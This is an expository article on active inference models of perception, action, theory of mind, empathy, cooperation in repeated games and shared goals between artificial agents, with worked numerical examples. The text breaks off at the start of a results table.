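# Active inference models of empathy, shared goals and care for others

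## How active inference describes an agent that acts

Active inference is a mathematical theory of perception, learning and action. Karl Friston of University College London and his co-authors developed it as an account of the brain, and engineers now also use it to build artificial agents. In this theory, an agent uses a model of the world to predict what it will observe. Perception and action both reduce free energy, a measure of the mismatch between those predictions and the agent's observations. The agent can revise its beliefs to fit what it observes, or act to bring about the observations it expects and prefers.

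Several researchers have extended the theory to agents that predict one another, share a goal, or include another agent's free energy in what they try to reduce. If an agent acts to reduce its own free energy, what would it mean for it to care about someone else's? Care here means valuing another's good for its own sake, not only as a means to one's own ends. The answer depends on what free energy measures and on which of several quantities "someone else's free energy" refers to.

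Words such as "belief" and "preference" have minimal, technical meanings in this literature. In *Active inference on discrete state-spaces*, Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) use "belief" to mean a probability distribution over some variable, such as a position, and distinguish this from its everyday meaning. A program that runs a thermostat can have beliefs and preferences of this kind.

### Beliefs, surprise and variational free energy

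A generative model is the agent's probability model of how hidden states and actions produce its observations. A hidden state is a feature of the world that the agent cannot observe directly, such as the temperature of a room. An observation is what reaches its sensors, such as the reading on a thermometer. The model contains the probability of each observation in each state, the probability of moving from one state to another under each action, and the agent's starting beliefs.

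Suppose an agent is in a room that is either warm or cold. Before it looks at the thermometer, it assigns a probability of 0.2 to warm and 0.8 to cold. The thermometer is right nine times in ten, so the probability of a warm reading is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and the probability of a cold reading is 0.74. The surprise of an observation o is −ln p(o), measured in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. A warm reading therefore has a surprise of 1.35 nats and a cold reading only 0.30. Surprise in this sense measures how improbable an observation is, and Da Costa and colleagues point out that the agent need not consciously feel anything.

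With two states the sum is easy. In a realistic model it runs over every combination of hidden states and is out of reach, so the agent works with a substitute. It keeps an approximate belief q(s) about the state and adjusts that belief to minimise the variational free energy:

F = E_q[ln q(s) − ln p(o, s)] = D[q(s) ‖ p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

E_q is the average under q. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio between two distributions, which is zero when they match and positive otherwise. Because D is never negative, F is an upper bound on the surprise. Lowering F moves the agent's belief towards p(s | o), the correct answer by Bayes' rule.

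Suppose the thermometer reads warm. If the agent leaves its belief in warmth at 0.2, F is 1.86 nats. In this theory, perception is the revision of that belief to lower F. Bayes' rule gives a revised belief of 0.69, which lowers F to 1.35 nats. This equals the surprise, and no further revision of the belief can lower F.

If the thermometer had read cold, the surprise would have been 0.30 nats. These figures don't depend on what the agent wants, so an agent that hates the cold still has a low variational free energy if it expects cold and observes it.

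### Scoring a plan

Choosing an action requires a different quantity, because the observations that the action will bring have not yet arrived. Variational free energy (F) assigns a number to a belief and measures how well a model fits past observations, whereas expected free energy (G) assigns a number to a plan, or future course of action. Their formulas have a similar form. F also equals complexity (how far the belief has moved from its starting point) minus accuracy (how well the belief predicts the observation). In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), complexity becomes risk and accuracy becomes ambiguity when the formula is applied to the future.

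A plan π is a sequence of actions, which most of the literature calls a policy. van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, write its score in two equivalent ways. One of them is

G(π) = D[q(o | π) ‖ C(o)] + E_q(s | π)[H[p(o | s)]]

The first term is risk: the divergence between the outcomes the agent predicts under the plan and the outcomes it prefers. C is the preference prior, the probability distribution over outcomes that encodes what the agent wants. The second term is ambiguity. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the term is the uncertainty about observations that would remain even if the agent knew the state. A low G is good. The other form is

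G(π) = −E_q(o | π)[D[q(s | o, π) ‖ q(s | π)]] − E_q(o | π)[ln C(o)]

Here the first average is information gain, which is how much the agent expects the observations to change its beliefs. The second average is expected value. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) define value in *Active inference and artificial reasoning* as the log probability of a preferred outcome, so an outcome with a preferred probability of 0.9 has a value of −0.11 and one with 0.1 has a value of −2.30.

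An appendix to *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) shows that both forms contain the same terms, grouped differently. Information gain equals the entropy of the predicted observations minus the ambiguity. Risk equals minus that entropy minus expected value. Adding ambiguity to risk therefore gives minus information gain minus expected value. When the agent is also learning its model's parameters, many authors subtract a novelty term, which is the information the agent expects to gain about those parameters.

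Information gain matters most when an agent benefits from looking before it commits. Van Oostrum and colleagues use the T-maze, a standard test in which a reward lies in the left or right arm and an agent that enters an arm cannot leave. A third location holds no reward, but a cue there reveals which arm does. Visiting the cue takes the agent from even odds to certainty about the reward's location. This is a gain of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, and it counts in favor of every plan that includes the visit.

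There is some dispute over whether G follows from the same principle as F. In *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) derive G by minimising a single variational free energy. To do this, they add a preference prior and further "epistemic" priors to the generative model. In simulated mazes, the added priors produced information-seeking behaviour. The derivation shows that planning by expected free energy can be a case of ordinary variational inference, but arguably not that it must be, because Nuijten and colleagues choose the extra priors to produce G.

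Once each plan has a score, the agent draws one at random, with better plans more likely. In the notation of Albarracin, Pitliya and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Protentions in Multi-Agent Active Inference*, the rule is a softmax,

P(π) = exp(−γG(π)) / Σ exp(−γG(π′))

where the sum runs over all available plans. The number γ is the precision, which sets how sharply the agent favours its best-scoring plan. At γ = 0 it chooses blindly. As γ grows, it picks the best plan almost every time.

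### The warm room in full

Return to the room and replace the poor thermometer with a perfect one, so that ambiguity is zero and G is simply the divergence between predicted and preferred outcomes. The agent prefers warm with probability 0.9 and cold with probability 0.1. If it leaves the heater off, it predicts warm 0.2 and cold 0.8. Then

G(off) = 0.2 ln(0.2 / 0.9) + 0.8 ln(0.8 / 0.1) = −0.30 + 1.66 = 1.36 nats

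Suppose that switching on the heater would reverse the odds, to warm 0.8 and cold 0.2. Then

G(on) = 0.8 ln(0.8 / 0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2 / 0.1) = −0.09 + 0.14 = 0.04 nats

The agent switches on the heater with probability 0.79 when precision is 1 and above 0.99 when precision is 4. The other form of G gives the same scores. A third plan, using a heater that never fails, gives a less obvious result.

| Plan | Predicted warm / cold | Information gain | Expected value | G (nats) |
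|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater off | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.50 | −1.86 | 1.36 |
| Heater on | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.50 | −0.54 | 0.04 |
| Faultless heater | 1 / 0 | 0 | −0.11 | 0.11 |

The faultless heater has the best expected value but scores slightly worse than the heater that fails one time in five. Risk is lowest when the predicted outcomes match the preference prior, and this agent's prior gives a cold room a probability of 0.1, so a heater that failed exactly one time in ten would score zero. With a sharper preference, such as a probability of 0.999 for warmth, the faultless heater scores far better. A preference prior of 0.9 is therefore weaker than wanting warmth as much as possible, which matters to anyone who reads G as a measure of an agent's welfare.

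With the poor thermometer and the heater off, the predicted readings become 0.26 warm and 0.74 cold, and risk falls to 1.16 nats. Ambiguity adds 0.33, for a total of 1.48. The same plan in the same room now scores worse because the observations are uncertain.

Boik, Esterhuysen and colleagues (2025), in *EcoNet*, simulated a more elaborate agent of this type. It can heat, cool or switch off, and at every two-hour step it scores all 729 possible plans for the next six steps. Its target is 18 °C when the room is occupied and 16 °C when it is empty. The researchers deliberately gave it an underpowered heating and cooling system, but its gaps from target still added up to only 22 degrees over a day, against 64 degrees for a house with no system. When it started with no knowledge of how the house gains and loses heat, it reached the same performance by the fortieth simulated day.

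A second agent in the same house controls a battery and prefers cheap, low-emission electricity, which can conflict with keeping the room warm. The thermostat agent sends its planned energy use to the battery agent, which plans around it. Neither agent includes the other's score in its own. Two active inference agents can thus adjust to each other through information alone, without anything resembling concern.

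### Where preferences come from

The outcome in the warm room depended on the figures 0.9 and 0.1, which do not follow from the theory. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) note that modellers generally have to specify the preference prior in advance, since active inference agents mostly do not learn their preferences. The prior also tends to stay fixed. In *As One and Many*, Waade, Olesen and colleagues (2025) explain that the prior can work as a preference because an agent that cannot revise it can reduce the mismatch only by acting.

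Torresan and colleagues tested how much the choice matters. Their agents had to cross a grid of nine squares from one corner to the opposite one. Some had a "hard" preference, with nearly all the probability on one square, and others a "soft" one that spread it out. Some also had a separate preferred square for each time step, which amounts to a route. There were ten agents of each kind, and each had 200 attempts. With a hard preference and a route, every agent succeeded from the eighth attempt onwards. Agents without a route did less well, with at least 60 per cent of them succeeding on most later attempts, but they found all six shortest paths and learned more about how the grid worked. The modeller's choice of preferences had shaped what the agents came to know as well as what they achieved. An agent that favours someone else's good would need a comparable choice, whether the modeller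 writes it into the preference prior or into the rule for scoring plans. (A modeller can write any reward function as a preference prior by exponentiating it, which opens the way to the objection that the formalism is utility theory in other words.)

Authors also disagree about whether preferences are part of the generative model. Da Costa and colleagues include them as an "optimism bias", meaning that the agent rates the sensations it prefers as more likely, and its preferences are what it believes it will work towards. Van Oostrum and colleagues keep the preference prior separate from the generative model, as the warm-room example does. A cold room that the agent predicted is then unwelcome but unsurprising, whereas under an optimism bias it can count as surprising because it is unwelcome.

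In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024) attribute some inconsistencies in the literature to this double use. Authors write P(o) both for preferences, which usually stay constant, and for the probability of an observation under the model, which changes as evidence comes in. Champion and colleagues tried to derive four published versions of expected free energy from one definition. One candidate yields all four, but only for a limited class of preferences, and nobody has yet justified it. Another has a justification but yields only two. This criticism does not affect the equality between the two forms of G given above, because that equality holds for any preference prior that stays outside the model. It is a bigger problem for the claim that agents "minimise surprise", which, applied to another person, could mean giving them what they want or what they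 predict.

### What "another's free energy" can mean

Active inference is linked to a broader claim from physics, the free energy principle. The principle applies to any system with a Markov blanket, a set of states that statistically separates the system from its surroundings. The blanket consists of sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. Da Costa and colleagues give the skin of the human body as an example. According to the principle, a system that maintains such a boundary behaves as if it were minimising the variational free energy of its sensory states. Many versions also assume that the system keeps returning to a characteristic range of conditions. Waade and colleagues observe that researchers can use active inference to model behaviour whether or not they accept the principle. The models of empathy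 and shared goals can mostly be judged without accepting it either.

The Markov blanket matters for the question about care because a second agent has one too. Suppose a housemate shares the room and likes it cool, with a preferred probability of 0.3 for warm and 0.7 for cold. "The housemate's free energy" can then refer to three things.

The housemate's free energy can mean their present variational free energy, which measures how well their beliefs fit what they are observing now. Someone who expects a stuffy room and walks into one has low variational free energy, no matter how uncomfortable the air is.

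It can mean the housemate's expected free energy for the housemate's own plans, such as opening a window or leaving. This quantity depends on preferences, which brings it closer to the everyday idea of how well things are going for someone. Each plan has its own score, so a modeller who wants a single figure has to choose how to get it, for instance by taking the score of the best plan or an average weighted by how likely the housemate is to choose each plan.

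It can also mean the first agent's estimate of either quantity. The housemate's beliefs and preferences lie outside the first agent's Markov blanket, so the first agent can only base its decision on an estimate of them, which can be wrong. *An Investigation of the Free Energy Principle for Emotion Recognition* (Demekas, Parr and Friston, 2020) likewise treats another person's emotional states as external states that the observer has to infer from a voice or a face. Under the housemate's own preferences, switching on the heater raises the risk from 0.03 to 0.53 nats. If the first agent assumes that the housemate shares its preferences, it will estimate that the risk falls from 1.36 to 0.04 nats. It might then turn on the heater for the housemate's sake and leave the housemate worse off.

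*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent two separate estimates. The first scores the actions open to the agent's partner, and the agent uses it to predict what the partner will do. The second scores the agent's own candidate action by how the partner would fare if the agent took it, and the model attaches a weight to this estimate. An agent can therefore predict its partner accurately without taking the partner's welfare into account. In the shared room, for example, it could foresee that the housemate will open a window while ignoring how the heater affects the housemate.

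### Three components of empathy

Psychologists draw a corresponding distinction within empathy. Albarracin and colleagues distinguish cognitive empathy (inferring what another agent believes, wants or feels), affective empathy (having one's own state changed by another's) and empathic concern (giving weight to another's welfare in one's own choices). In the shared room, the agent would show cognitive empathy by working out that the housemate likes the cold. It would show affective empathy if the housemate's discomfort changed its own state and left it worse off too. It would show empathic concern if it left the heater off and accepted a higher expected free energy because of what the heat does to the housemate.

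Albarracin and colleagues describe these components as neurally and functionally dissociable in people, citing Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues (2009) and Arioli and colleagues (2021). Their own experiments use only simulated agents, so the evidence about people comes from that earlier research. In everyday life, a skilled fraudster understands exactly what a victim hopes for but gives the victim's welfare no weight, and a passenger who catches a neighbour's fear of flying may ask for another seat instead of comforting the neighbour.

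Empathic concern is the component of empathy closest to care, but the two can differ. An agent may give weight to a housemate's comfort only because an irritated housemate will switch off the heating, and for a long time its choices might look the same as those of an agent that cares. The 2026 model represents empathic concern as the weight on the partner's outcomes and cognitive empathy as the agent's model of its partner. It leaves out affective empathy. According to Albarracin and colleagues, earlier active inference work on theory of mind (modelling another agent's beliefs, goals or likely actions) addressed only cognitive empathy, and dealt mainly with predicting what the other agent would do.

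## Predicting what another agent will do

An agent cannot observe its partner's beliefs and preferences, but it can infer them from what the partner does. To do this, it needs a second generative model alongside its own that describes how someone with particular beliefs and preferences would act. Modelers often assume that the partner scores and chooses plans the same way the agent does.

The agent can also use the model to infer another agent's goals from its actions. Suppose the agent in the warm room has switched on the heater and does not know whether its housemate likes the room cool (a preferred probability of 0.3 for warm) or warm (0.9). Opening the window would return the probabilities to 0.2 for warm and 0.8 for cold. For a housemate who likes it cool, opening the window scores 0.03 nats and leaving it shut scores 0.53, where lower is better, so at a precision of 1 this housemate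 opens it with probability 0.62. A housemate who likes it warm opens it with probability 0.21. If the agent initially considers both preferences equally likely and sees the housemate open the window, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the housemate likes it cool to 0.75. If the housemate opens it again the next evening, that probability rises to 0.90.

The agent can then plan around the housemate's likely response. Once it is sure that the housemate likes a cool room, it expects switching on the heater to produce a warm room with probability 0.43 instead of 0.8, and the score for that action worsens from 0.04 to about 0.7 nats.

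### Planning with a model of the partner

Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, built a planner of this kind that is not tied to one task. Their agent keeps separate beliefs about its own state, the world, the partner's state, and what the partner believes about the world, so it can represent a partner's false beliefs. If someone moves the partner's keys from the table to a drawer while the partner is out, the agent can believe that the keys are in the drawer and that the partner will look on the table.

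The planner extends a method called sophisticated inference, in which an agent predicts how its beliefs will change after each step as well as what will happen. It builds a tree of possible futures:

1. The agent lists the partner's possible actions and scores them using the partner's preferences and supposed beliefs. It also works out how each action would change those beliefs.
2. It treats that change as evidence about the world, updates its own beliefs, and scores its own actions against each action of the partner.
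3. It predicts what it would observe after each pair of actions.
4. It predicts what the partner would observe, and updates its picture of the partner's beliefs.
5. It passes the scores back from the ends of the branches to the first move, weighting them by how likely each observation and each action of the partner is.

The agent repeats the first four steps to extend the tree further into the future, dropping unlikely branches to keep the calculation manageable.

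Pitliya and colleagues tested the planner on a three-by-three grid. In the comparison condition, both agents used sophisticated inference but neither modelled the other's decisions. In the test condition, only one agent had the partner model.

In the first task, two agents start at opposite corners and have to swap places. They can move in eight directions or stay put, and they plan three steps ahead. The quickest route takes two moves and runs through the central square, but agents that enter the same square get stuck there permanently. An agent without a partner model sees where the other agent is but treats all the other's legal moves as equally likely. Two such agents both headed for the centre, and neither reached its goal. The agent with a partner model predicted that the other would take the centre and went round it, so the two swapped places without colliding.

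In the second task, two agents search for apples. Apples can appear in the top and bottom rows, with a 25 per cent chance at each time step, and each agent can see only whether there is one on its own square. Both agents know of one apple in the bottom right corner and start equally far from it, but only one can eat it. Without a partner model, the focal agent and its rival both chose the known apple with probability 1.0, so one of them did not eat. With the model, the focal agent predicted that the other would go to the known apple, and it set off for an unexplored corner with probability 0.95, so both agents ate.

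These are demonstrations more than measurements, because Pitliya and colleagues report no averages over repeated runs and leave statistical comparisons to future work. They also gave the agent its partner's goals, whereas in the window example the goals had to be inferred. Both agents in the apple task started with the same knowledge, so the task did little to test whether the planner can represent a mistaken partner. The baseline was easy to beat in the first task, where a fixed rule of keeping out of the centre would have done as well as the planner. The planner's advantage is that the same procedure handled both tasks without such a rule, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of agents.

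### Cooperation in repeated games

Other researchers have used much simpler models of the partner and studied them over hundreds of rounds. *An analytical model of active inference in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Demekas, Heins and Klein, 2023) gives the agent no separate model of its partner. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In this version, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. The agent's hidden state is the joint outcome of the last round. The agent learns which outcome tends to follow which, given its own move, and its model represents the partner only through these learned patterns.

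At first the agent has no idea what its partner will do, so it expects an average payoff of 3 from defecting and 2 from cooperating, and it defects. Two identical agents that always take the better-scoring action defect together, and each gradually learns that defecting earns 2 rather than 4, until cooperating looks better. The agents then alternate between the two moves until they have learned that defecting after mutual cooperation doesn't earn 4 either. After that they always cooperate. Demekas, Heins and Klein derived approximate formulas for the timing. Permanent cooperation begins after about one and a half times as many rounds as the first attempt to cooperate, and doubling the learning rate roughly halves the number of rounds before each.

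The agents have by then learned a strategy known as Pavlov, in which a player cooperates if both players made the same move in the last round and defects otherwise. Their cooperation does not depend on how the opponent fares. When the researchers switched off learning and paired a trained agent with an opponent that moved at random, the agent defected after rounds in which the two moves had differed.

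The result also depends heavily on the agents being identical. Identical agents always make the same move, so they experience only mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation has the higher payoff. If one agent learns faster, it tries cooperating while its partner still defects. It gets a payoff of 1, which discourages it from cooperating again, while its partner gets 4 and has more reason to keep defecting. Some pairs with unequal learning rates never escaped mutual defection. Adding randomness to the choice of action allowed more pairs to reach cooperation, because it made both agents more likely to try cooperating at the same time.

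In *Factorised Active Inference for Strategic Multi-Agent Interactions*, Ruiz-Serra, Sweeney and Harré (2025) gave each agent explicit beliefs about how inclined each player is to cooperate. The agent updates these beliefs after each round and combines them only when it plans, by multiplying the probabilities of the players' next moves. It does not know the others' payoffs, and its preferences depend only on its own. Because the beliefs are about individual players rather than joint outcomes, an agent can carry a player's reputation from one game into another.

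In one study, researchers had agents play 500 rounds of Chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome but each player does best by defecting against a cooperator. The agents then played 500 rounds of the Stag Hunt. In the two-player version, each player gets 4 if both cooperate, and a player who cooperates alone gets 1. A defector gets 3 if the partner cooperates and 2 otherwise. Cooperating is therefore in a player's interest if the other player is likely enough to cooperate too. The researchers ran each condition 50 times, and most pairs ended up cooperating.

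With three players, all three cooperated in every run when the stag required two hunters, but nobody cooperated in any run when it required three. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call this "somewhat paradoxical", but the payoffs largely explain it. Chicken had left each group with one defector and two cooperators. If two hunters are enough, the cooperators get 4 by continuing to cooperate, and the defector can improve from 3 to 4 by joining them. If the hunt needs all three, each cooperator expects it to fail and can improve from 1 to 2 by defecting.

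Making defection less rewarding helped in only a minority of runs. Letting the group play the easier hunt before the harder one worked better, although the agents had no more regard for one another than before. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues attribute the improvement to trust, which in this model is a high predicted probability that the others will cooperate.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also added up the agents' expected free energies. Each agent tried to lower its own, but the group's total did not necessarily reach its minimum. In three-player Chicken, the total rose as play settled down because two of the three players ended up with the worse action.

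### Agents that share beliefs

Agents that can communicate do not have to infer everything from behaviour. Active inference treats a message as another observation. In *Belief sharing*, Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024) studied agents that search a network of locations for an object, using a sensor that is right 80 per cent of the time. In the simplest scheme, each agent sends its whole current belief about the object's location, and the receiver treats it as new evidence.

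The belief an agent sends includes its prior assumptions as well as its evidence. If the receiver shares those assumptions, it will count them twice. Suppose two agents each start with a probability of 0.6 for location A and 0.4 for location B. If they exchange beliefs and each multiplies the other's into its own, both arrive at 0.69 for A. A second exchange raises this to 0.84 and a third to 0.96, even though neither agent has looked at either location.

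The simulations produced this kind of echo chamber. In one, two agents started with a weak belief that the object was at one of two locations. They could not gather evidence about where it was, but their confidence grew anyway. In another, four agents began with a strong false belief about one location. All of them eventually visited it, but the messages from the others outweighed what they saw there, and they could not rule it out. Çatal and colleagues call this self-doubt.

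Their remedy is to send only what the latest observation implies about the object's location, without the prior. The receiver can then treat the message as an extra observation. This removed both problems in the same simulations. However, in a broader test that ran every combination of starting points and object locations five times, agents using the two schemes found the object about equally often. Both groups did better than agents that did not communicate and agents that moved at random. In this task, the choice of message mattered mainly when the agents began with a shared bias.

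The agents also had no reason to mislead each other, because both wanted to see the same object and neither lost anything when the other found it.

### Why prediction is not concern

The agents' interests also largely coincide in the corner-swapping task. A collision would ruin both agents' plans, so an agent that foresees one will avoid it for its own sake, which also benefits its partner. Pitliya and colleagues gave the agents no preference against collisions. The apple task involves more conflict, but the agent still had a selfish reason to go elsewhere, because an apple that its partner is about to take is worth less to it than an unexplored square that might hold another. If the agent had known that the other squares would stay empty, it would have had no reason in the model to leave the apple to its partner.

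The score that the planner assigns to a pair of actions shows why. Leaving out the time indices, it is

G = E[−ln P(o_f | C_f) − D[q(s_f | o_f) ‖ q(s_f)]] + E[G at the next step]

where f marks the focal agent, the one doing the planning. The value term uses only its own preferences, C_f, and the information gain is also its own. The partner's preferences, C_o, appear in a different formula, P(a_o) = σ(−G(a_o | C_o)), where σ is the softmax. This gives the probability of the partner's next action, a_o. Two partners with opposite preferences who would nevertheless behave identically, and hold the same beliefs about the world, are therefore interchangeable to the agent. One might be getting everything it wants and the other nothing, and G would be the same.

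When interests conflict, better prediction can make things worse for the partner. The agent in the warm room expects its housemate to open the window, which raises the score for the heater to about 0.7 nats. If the agent can lock the window, doing so returns the score to 0.04 and becomes its best plan. The more accurately it predicts the housemate, the stronger its reason to lock the window. This leaves the housemate in a room that is probably too warm for them. Pitliya and colleagues have not tested their planner in competitive tasks. Albarracin and colleagues found that predicting the partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not lead to cooperation when the agent gave no weight to the partner's outcomes.

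Inferring emotions raises the same issue. Demekas, Parr and Friston outline a device that would infer its user's emotions from voice, face and posture. Existing systems mostly classify images passively, but this device would act when it was uncertain, for example by displaying the facial expression whose effect on the user it expected to be most informative. (*Active Inference for Micro-Gesture Recognition*, from 2026, extends the approach to small body movements.) Demekas, Parr and Friston include no simulations, but they state explicitly that the device would not need any preferred outcomes. It could recognise sadness very reliably and have no preference about whether the sadness continued. Designers could later add preferences that led the device to steer its user towards a state they had chosen, such as calm, even if the user wanted something else.

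### The enactive objection

Most of these designs treat the partner's mind as hidden and have the agent infer its contents. Enactivists reject this starting point. They hold that cognition is an organism's active engagement with its surroundings, and that people understand each other mostly through skilled interaction rather than by theorizing about each other.

Hipólito and van Es (2022), in *Enactive-Dynamic Social Cognition and Active Inference*, argue that people in a live interaction have little to infer, because they create the situation together and grasp much of its meaning directly, through habits and a shared culture. Someone who has just arrived in a foreign country may have to puzzle out why people behave as they do, but they argue that theory-of-mind models treat everyone as if they were always in that position. In their view, these models confuse people taking part in a conversation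 with a scientist who studies it from outside and therefore needs a model of the speakers. They also find it circular to claim that infants acquire their culture by inferring other people's mental states, since those inferences would require concepts the infants haven't yet acquired.

Gallagher and Allen (2016) make an earlier, more conciliatory version of the objection in *Active inference, enactivism and the hermeneutics of social cognition*. They keep active inference but interpret it as a process of attunement. Seeing an angry face changes the observer's arousal and readiness to act, and they consider this change to be part of perceiving the anger rather than a reaction that follows once the brain has labelled it. They would also draw the relevant Markov blanket around people engaged with one another, whereas other authors draw it around a single brain.

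Modellers have several replies. One is to treat active inference purely as a tool for describing behaviour, as Hipólito and van Es themselves recommend. Two coupled pendulums fall into step as if each knew what the other was doing, but a scientist can model this without supposing that pendulums make inferences. But "theory of mind" then describes the scientist's model and not necessarily anything in the people being studied.

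Friston and Frith (2015) offer a more ambitious reply in *A Duet for one*. They argue that two brains with the same model of how they communicate do not have to predict each other at all. Each brain predicts the whole exchange, as though it were producing all of it, and enacts its own part. In related simulations, two songbirds that take turns singing and listening come to synchronise in this way. This account avoids an endless regress in which each agent models the other's model of itself, and it comes close to what enactivists mean by attunement. But it requires the two agents to be alike, and Gallagher and Allen point out that other people are often very different from us. A separate model of the other person is useful, for example, when a housemate has the opposite taste in temperature.

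In both of the repeated-game models, agents see every move their partners make, and only the next move is "hidden". People who know each other well are in the same position. The mathematics requires nothing more to be hidden, which is compatible with a good deal of direct understanding. The objection is even weaker for artificial agents, because the second model is there in the code. It applies mainly to claims that people understand one another in the same way.

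Gallagher and Allen's account is still relevant to care. These models separate predicting another's state from being affected by it, but if perceiving someone's distress already changes the perceiver, the two may not be separate in people. Being affected by someone does not necessarily mean being concerned for them, since two fencers are closely attuned to each other's movements while each is trying to score a hit.

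## How agents come to share a goal

Two people carrying a table have to put it down in the same place, which they may not have discussed. Predicting each other's steps helps little if one is heading for the window and the other for the door, so each has to settle on a destination for the pair. Researchers have simulated active inference agents that do this in a maze, and others that pursue a common target on a ring of cells. In more abstract work, researchers are trying to define mathematically what it means for several agents to have the same expectation about what comes next.

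### Inferring a goal for the pair

In *Interactive Inference*, Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo (2022) place two agents at opposite ends of a maze with 21 squares. A red button lies on one side of the centre and a blue button on the other. The agents win if both finish at the same button and lose if they finish at different ones. Each can reach either button in three moves through a central corridor or five round the edge.

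Each agent's hidden states are its own position, its partner's position and the goal of the pair. The goal has four possible values: both press red, both press blue, and two in which they press different buttons. With 21 possible positions for each agent, this makes 21 × 21 × 4 = 1,764 possible states. It is the pair's goal only in the sense that it describes what both agents will do. Each agent has its own copy of the model and its own probabilities for the four values, so the agents can disagree about the goal.

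One round of the simulation goes as follows:

1. Each agent observes both positions and receives its partner's last action.
2. It updates its probabilities for the four joint goals. It assumes that its partner moves efficiently, so a position closer to the red button counts as evidence for red.
3. It scores plans for the pair, covering its partner's moves as well as its own.
4. It carries out its own part of a plan for one move, which gives its partner new evidence in the next round.

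The strength of the evidence depends on distance. Leaving out a factor that weakens the evidence when an agent starts with a firm belief, a position supports red to the degree

v(red) = d(blue) / (d(red) + d(blue))

where d is the straight-line distance to each button. An agent in the central corridor is equally far from both, so its position supports each goal at 0.5 and its partner learns nothing until the final move. The edge route is more informative. On a square grid, the first four positions along the edge route to red support red at 0.59, 0.62, 0.69 and 0.75. Suppose the partner starts with even odds on "both red" and "both blue", stays equally far from the two buttons, and treats these numbers as likelihoods. By Bayes' rule, its probability for "both red" rises to 0.59, 0.70, 0.84 and then 0.94, all before the other agent has reached the button.

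In the first simulation, neither agent knew which button to press, and both started with those even odds. After each trial, they learned whether they had won and carried their beliefs into the next one. Maisto and colleagues capped the probability of either goal at 0.7 at the start of each trial, so that the agents stayed open to a change. Most failures came in the first few trials. Over 100 runs of 15 trials, the two agents' beliefs were close at first because both were equally unsure. The beliefs moved apart as the agents took up different hypotheses, then came together, after which the pairs succeeded almost every time.

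The researchers also occasionally switched one agent's belief, making it certain that the goal was the other colour. The pair usually took one or a few trials to realign. Agents with weak beliefs tended to follow their partners, but agents with strong beliefs kept heading for their own button, which explains the failures after a switch.

To test whether the agents could learn to coordinate from winning and losing alone, Maisto and colleagues ran a version in which a partner's position revealed nothing about the goal. The agents kept switching between buttons, their beliefs did not converge, and they succeeded much less often. However, Maisto and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to the results of each trial might have helped. The comparison shows that inference from movement was useful in this set-up, but not that agents need it to reach agreement. Neither agent preferred one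 colour to the other, so neither had to give anything up to agree.

### A leader that takes the longer route

In the second simulation, one agent, the leader, knew that the pair could win only at a particular button, such as the red one. It was sure that it would go there itself but considered its partner equally likely to go to either button. The other agent, the follower, knew only that both had to go to the same button.

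The leader usually took the longer route round the edge in the first five trials, when the follower was still unsure. By about the tenth trial, the leader had become more likely to take the short route through the corridor. In one example run of 30 trials, the pair failed only in the first two. Over 100 repetitions, the agents' beliefs converged and their success rate rose.

The leader communicates because its model includes a goal for the pair and its expected free energy includes information gain. Maisto and colleagues gave it no separate incentive to communicate. The leader knows its own half of the goal, so its remaining uncertainty is about the follower. A route that makes the follower's choice more predictable reduces this uncertainty and scores better. When the researchers removed the information-gain term from the score, the leader took the longer route significantly less often and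 the pair's success rate grew more slowly.

The pattern qualitatively resembles the results of an earlier experiment in which people played the same kind of maze game. The participants mostly took the direct route only when they judged that their partner was no longer uncertain. According to *Computational joint action*, earlier models of people acting together were either purely theoretical or reproduced only qualitative features of their behaviour.

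The leader takes the longer route because the two extra moves improve its own chances of winning, which gives that route the lower expected free energy. Maisto and colleagues describe the leader as giving up some efficiency, but by this measure it makes no sacrifice for its partner. The follower also benefits because it wins in the same trials.

The model also assumes that both agents know which goals are possible and what each position suggests about them. Pitliya and colleagues observe that models in this line of research mostly give all agents the same generative model. Maisto and colleagues leave competitive tasks, and tasks that mix competition with cooperation, to future research.

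Agents can coordinate without a joint goal. Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025), in *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, simulated 100 birds that each inferred a heading from their neighbours' headings. The birds formed a flock even though no bird's model contained a goal for the group.

### Shared and private targets

The two agents in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence* (Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor, 2021) each have a private target as well as a shared one, whereas the agents in the maze had no private targets. They live on a ring of 60 cells and do not know where they are on it. Each has a sensor that gives a one-bit chemical signal, and each can also detect its partner's last move and how far away the partner is. One agent's sensor is very good (perceptiveness 0.99) and the other's is very poor (0.05).

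Kaufmann and colleagues then switched two abilities on and off. One of them, theory of mind, lets the weak agent learn about its own position from the strong agent's behaviour. If the strong agent has stopped moving, it is probably at one of its targets, and the weak agent knows how far away that target is. The strong agent does not use theory of mind, so the weak agent's wandering cannot mislead it.

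The other ability is goal alignment, which changes what both agents want:

b* = b*(shared) + (1 − γ) b*(private)

Here b* represents how strongly an agent wants to be in each cell. The private target counts fully at γ = 0 and not at all at γ = 1. The researchers used γ = 1 whenever they switched alignment on.

They ran each of the four combinations 180 times. For individual performance, they measured each agent's distance from its nearest target. For group performance, they imagined many copies of the pair as a single system and treated the agents' positions as that system's belief about where the food is. The system's free energy is low when the positions cluster at the food source.

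| Abilities | Weak agent | Targets pursued | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
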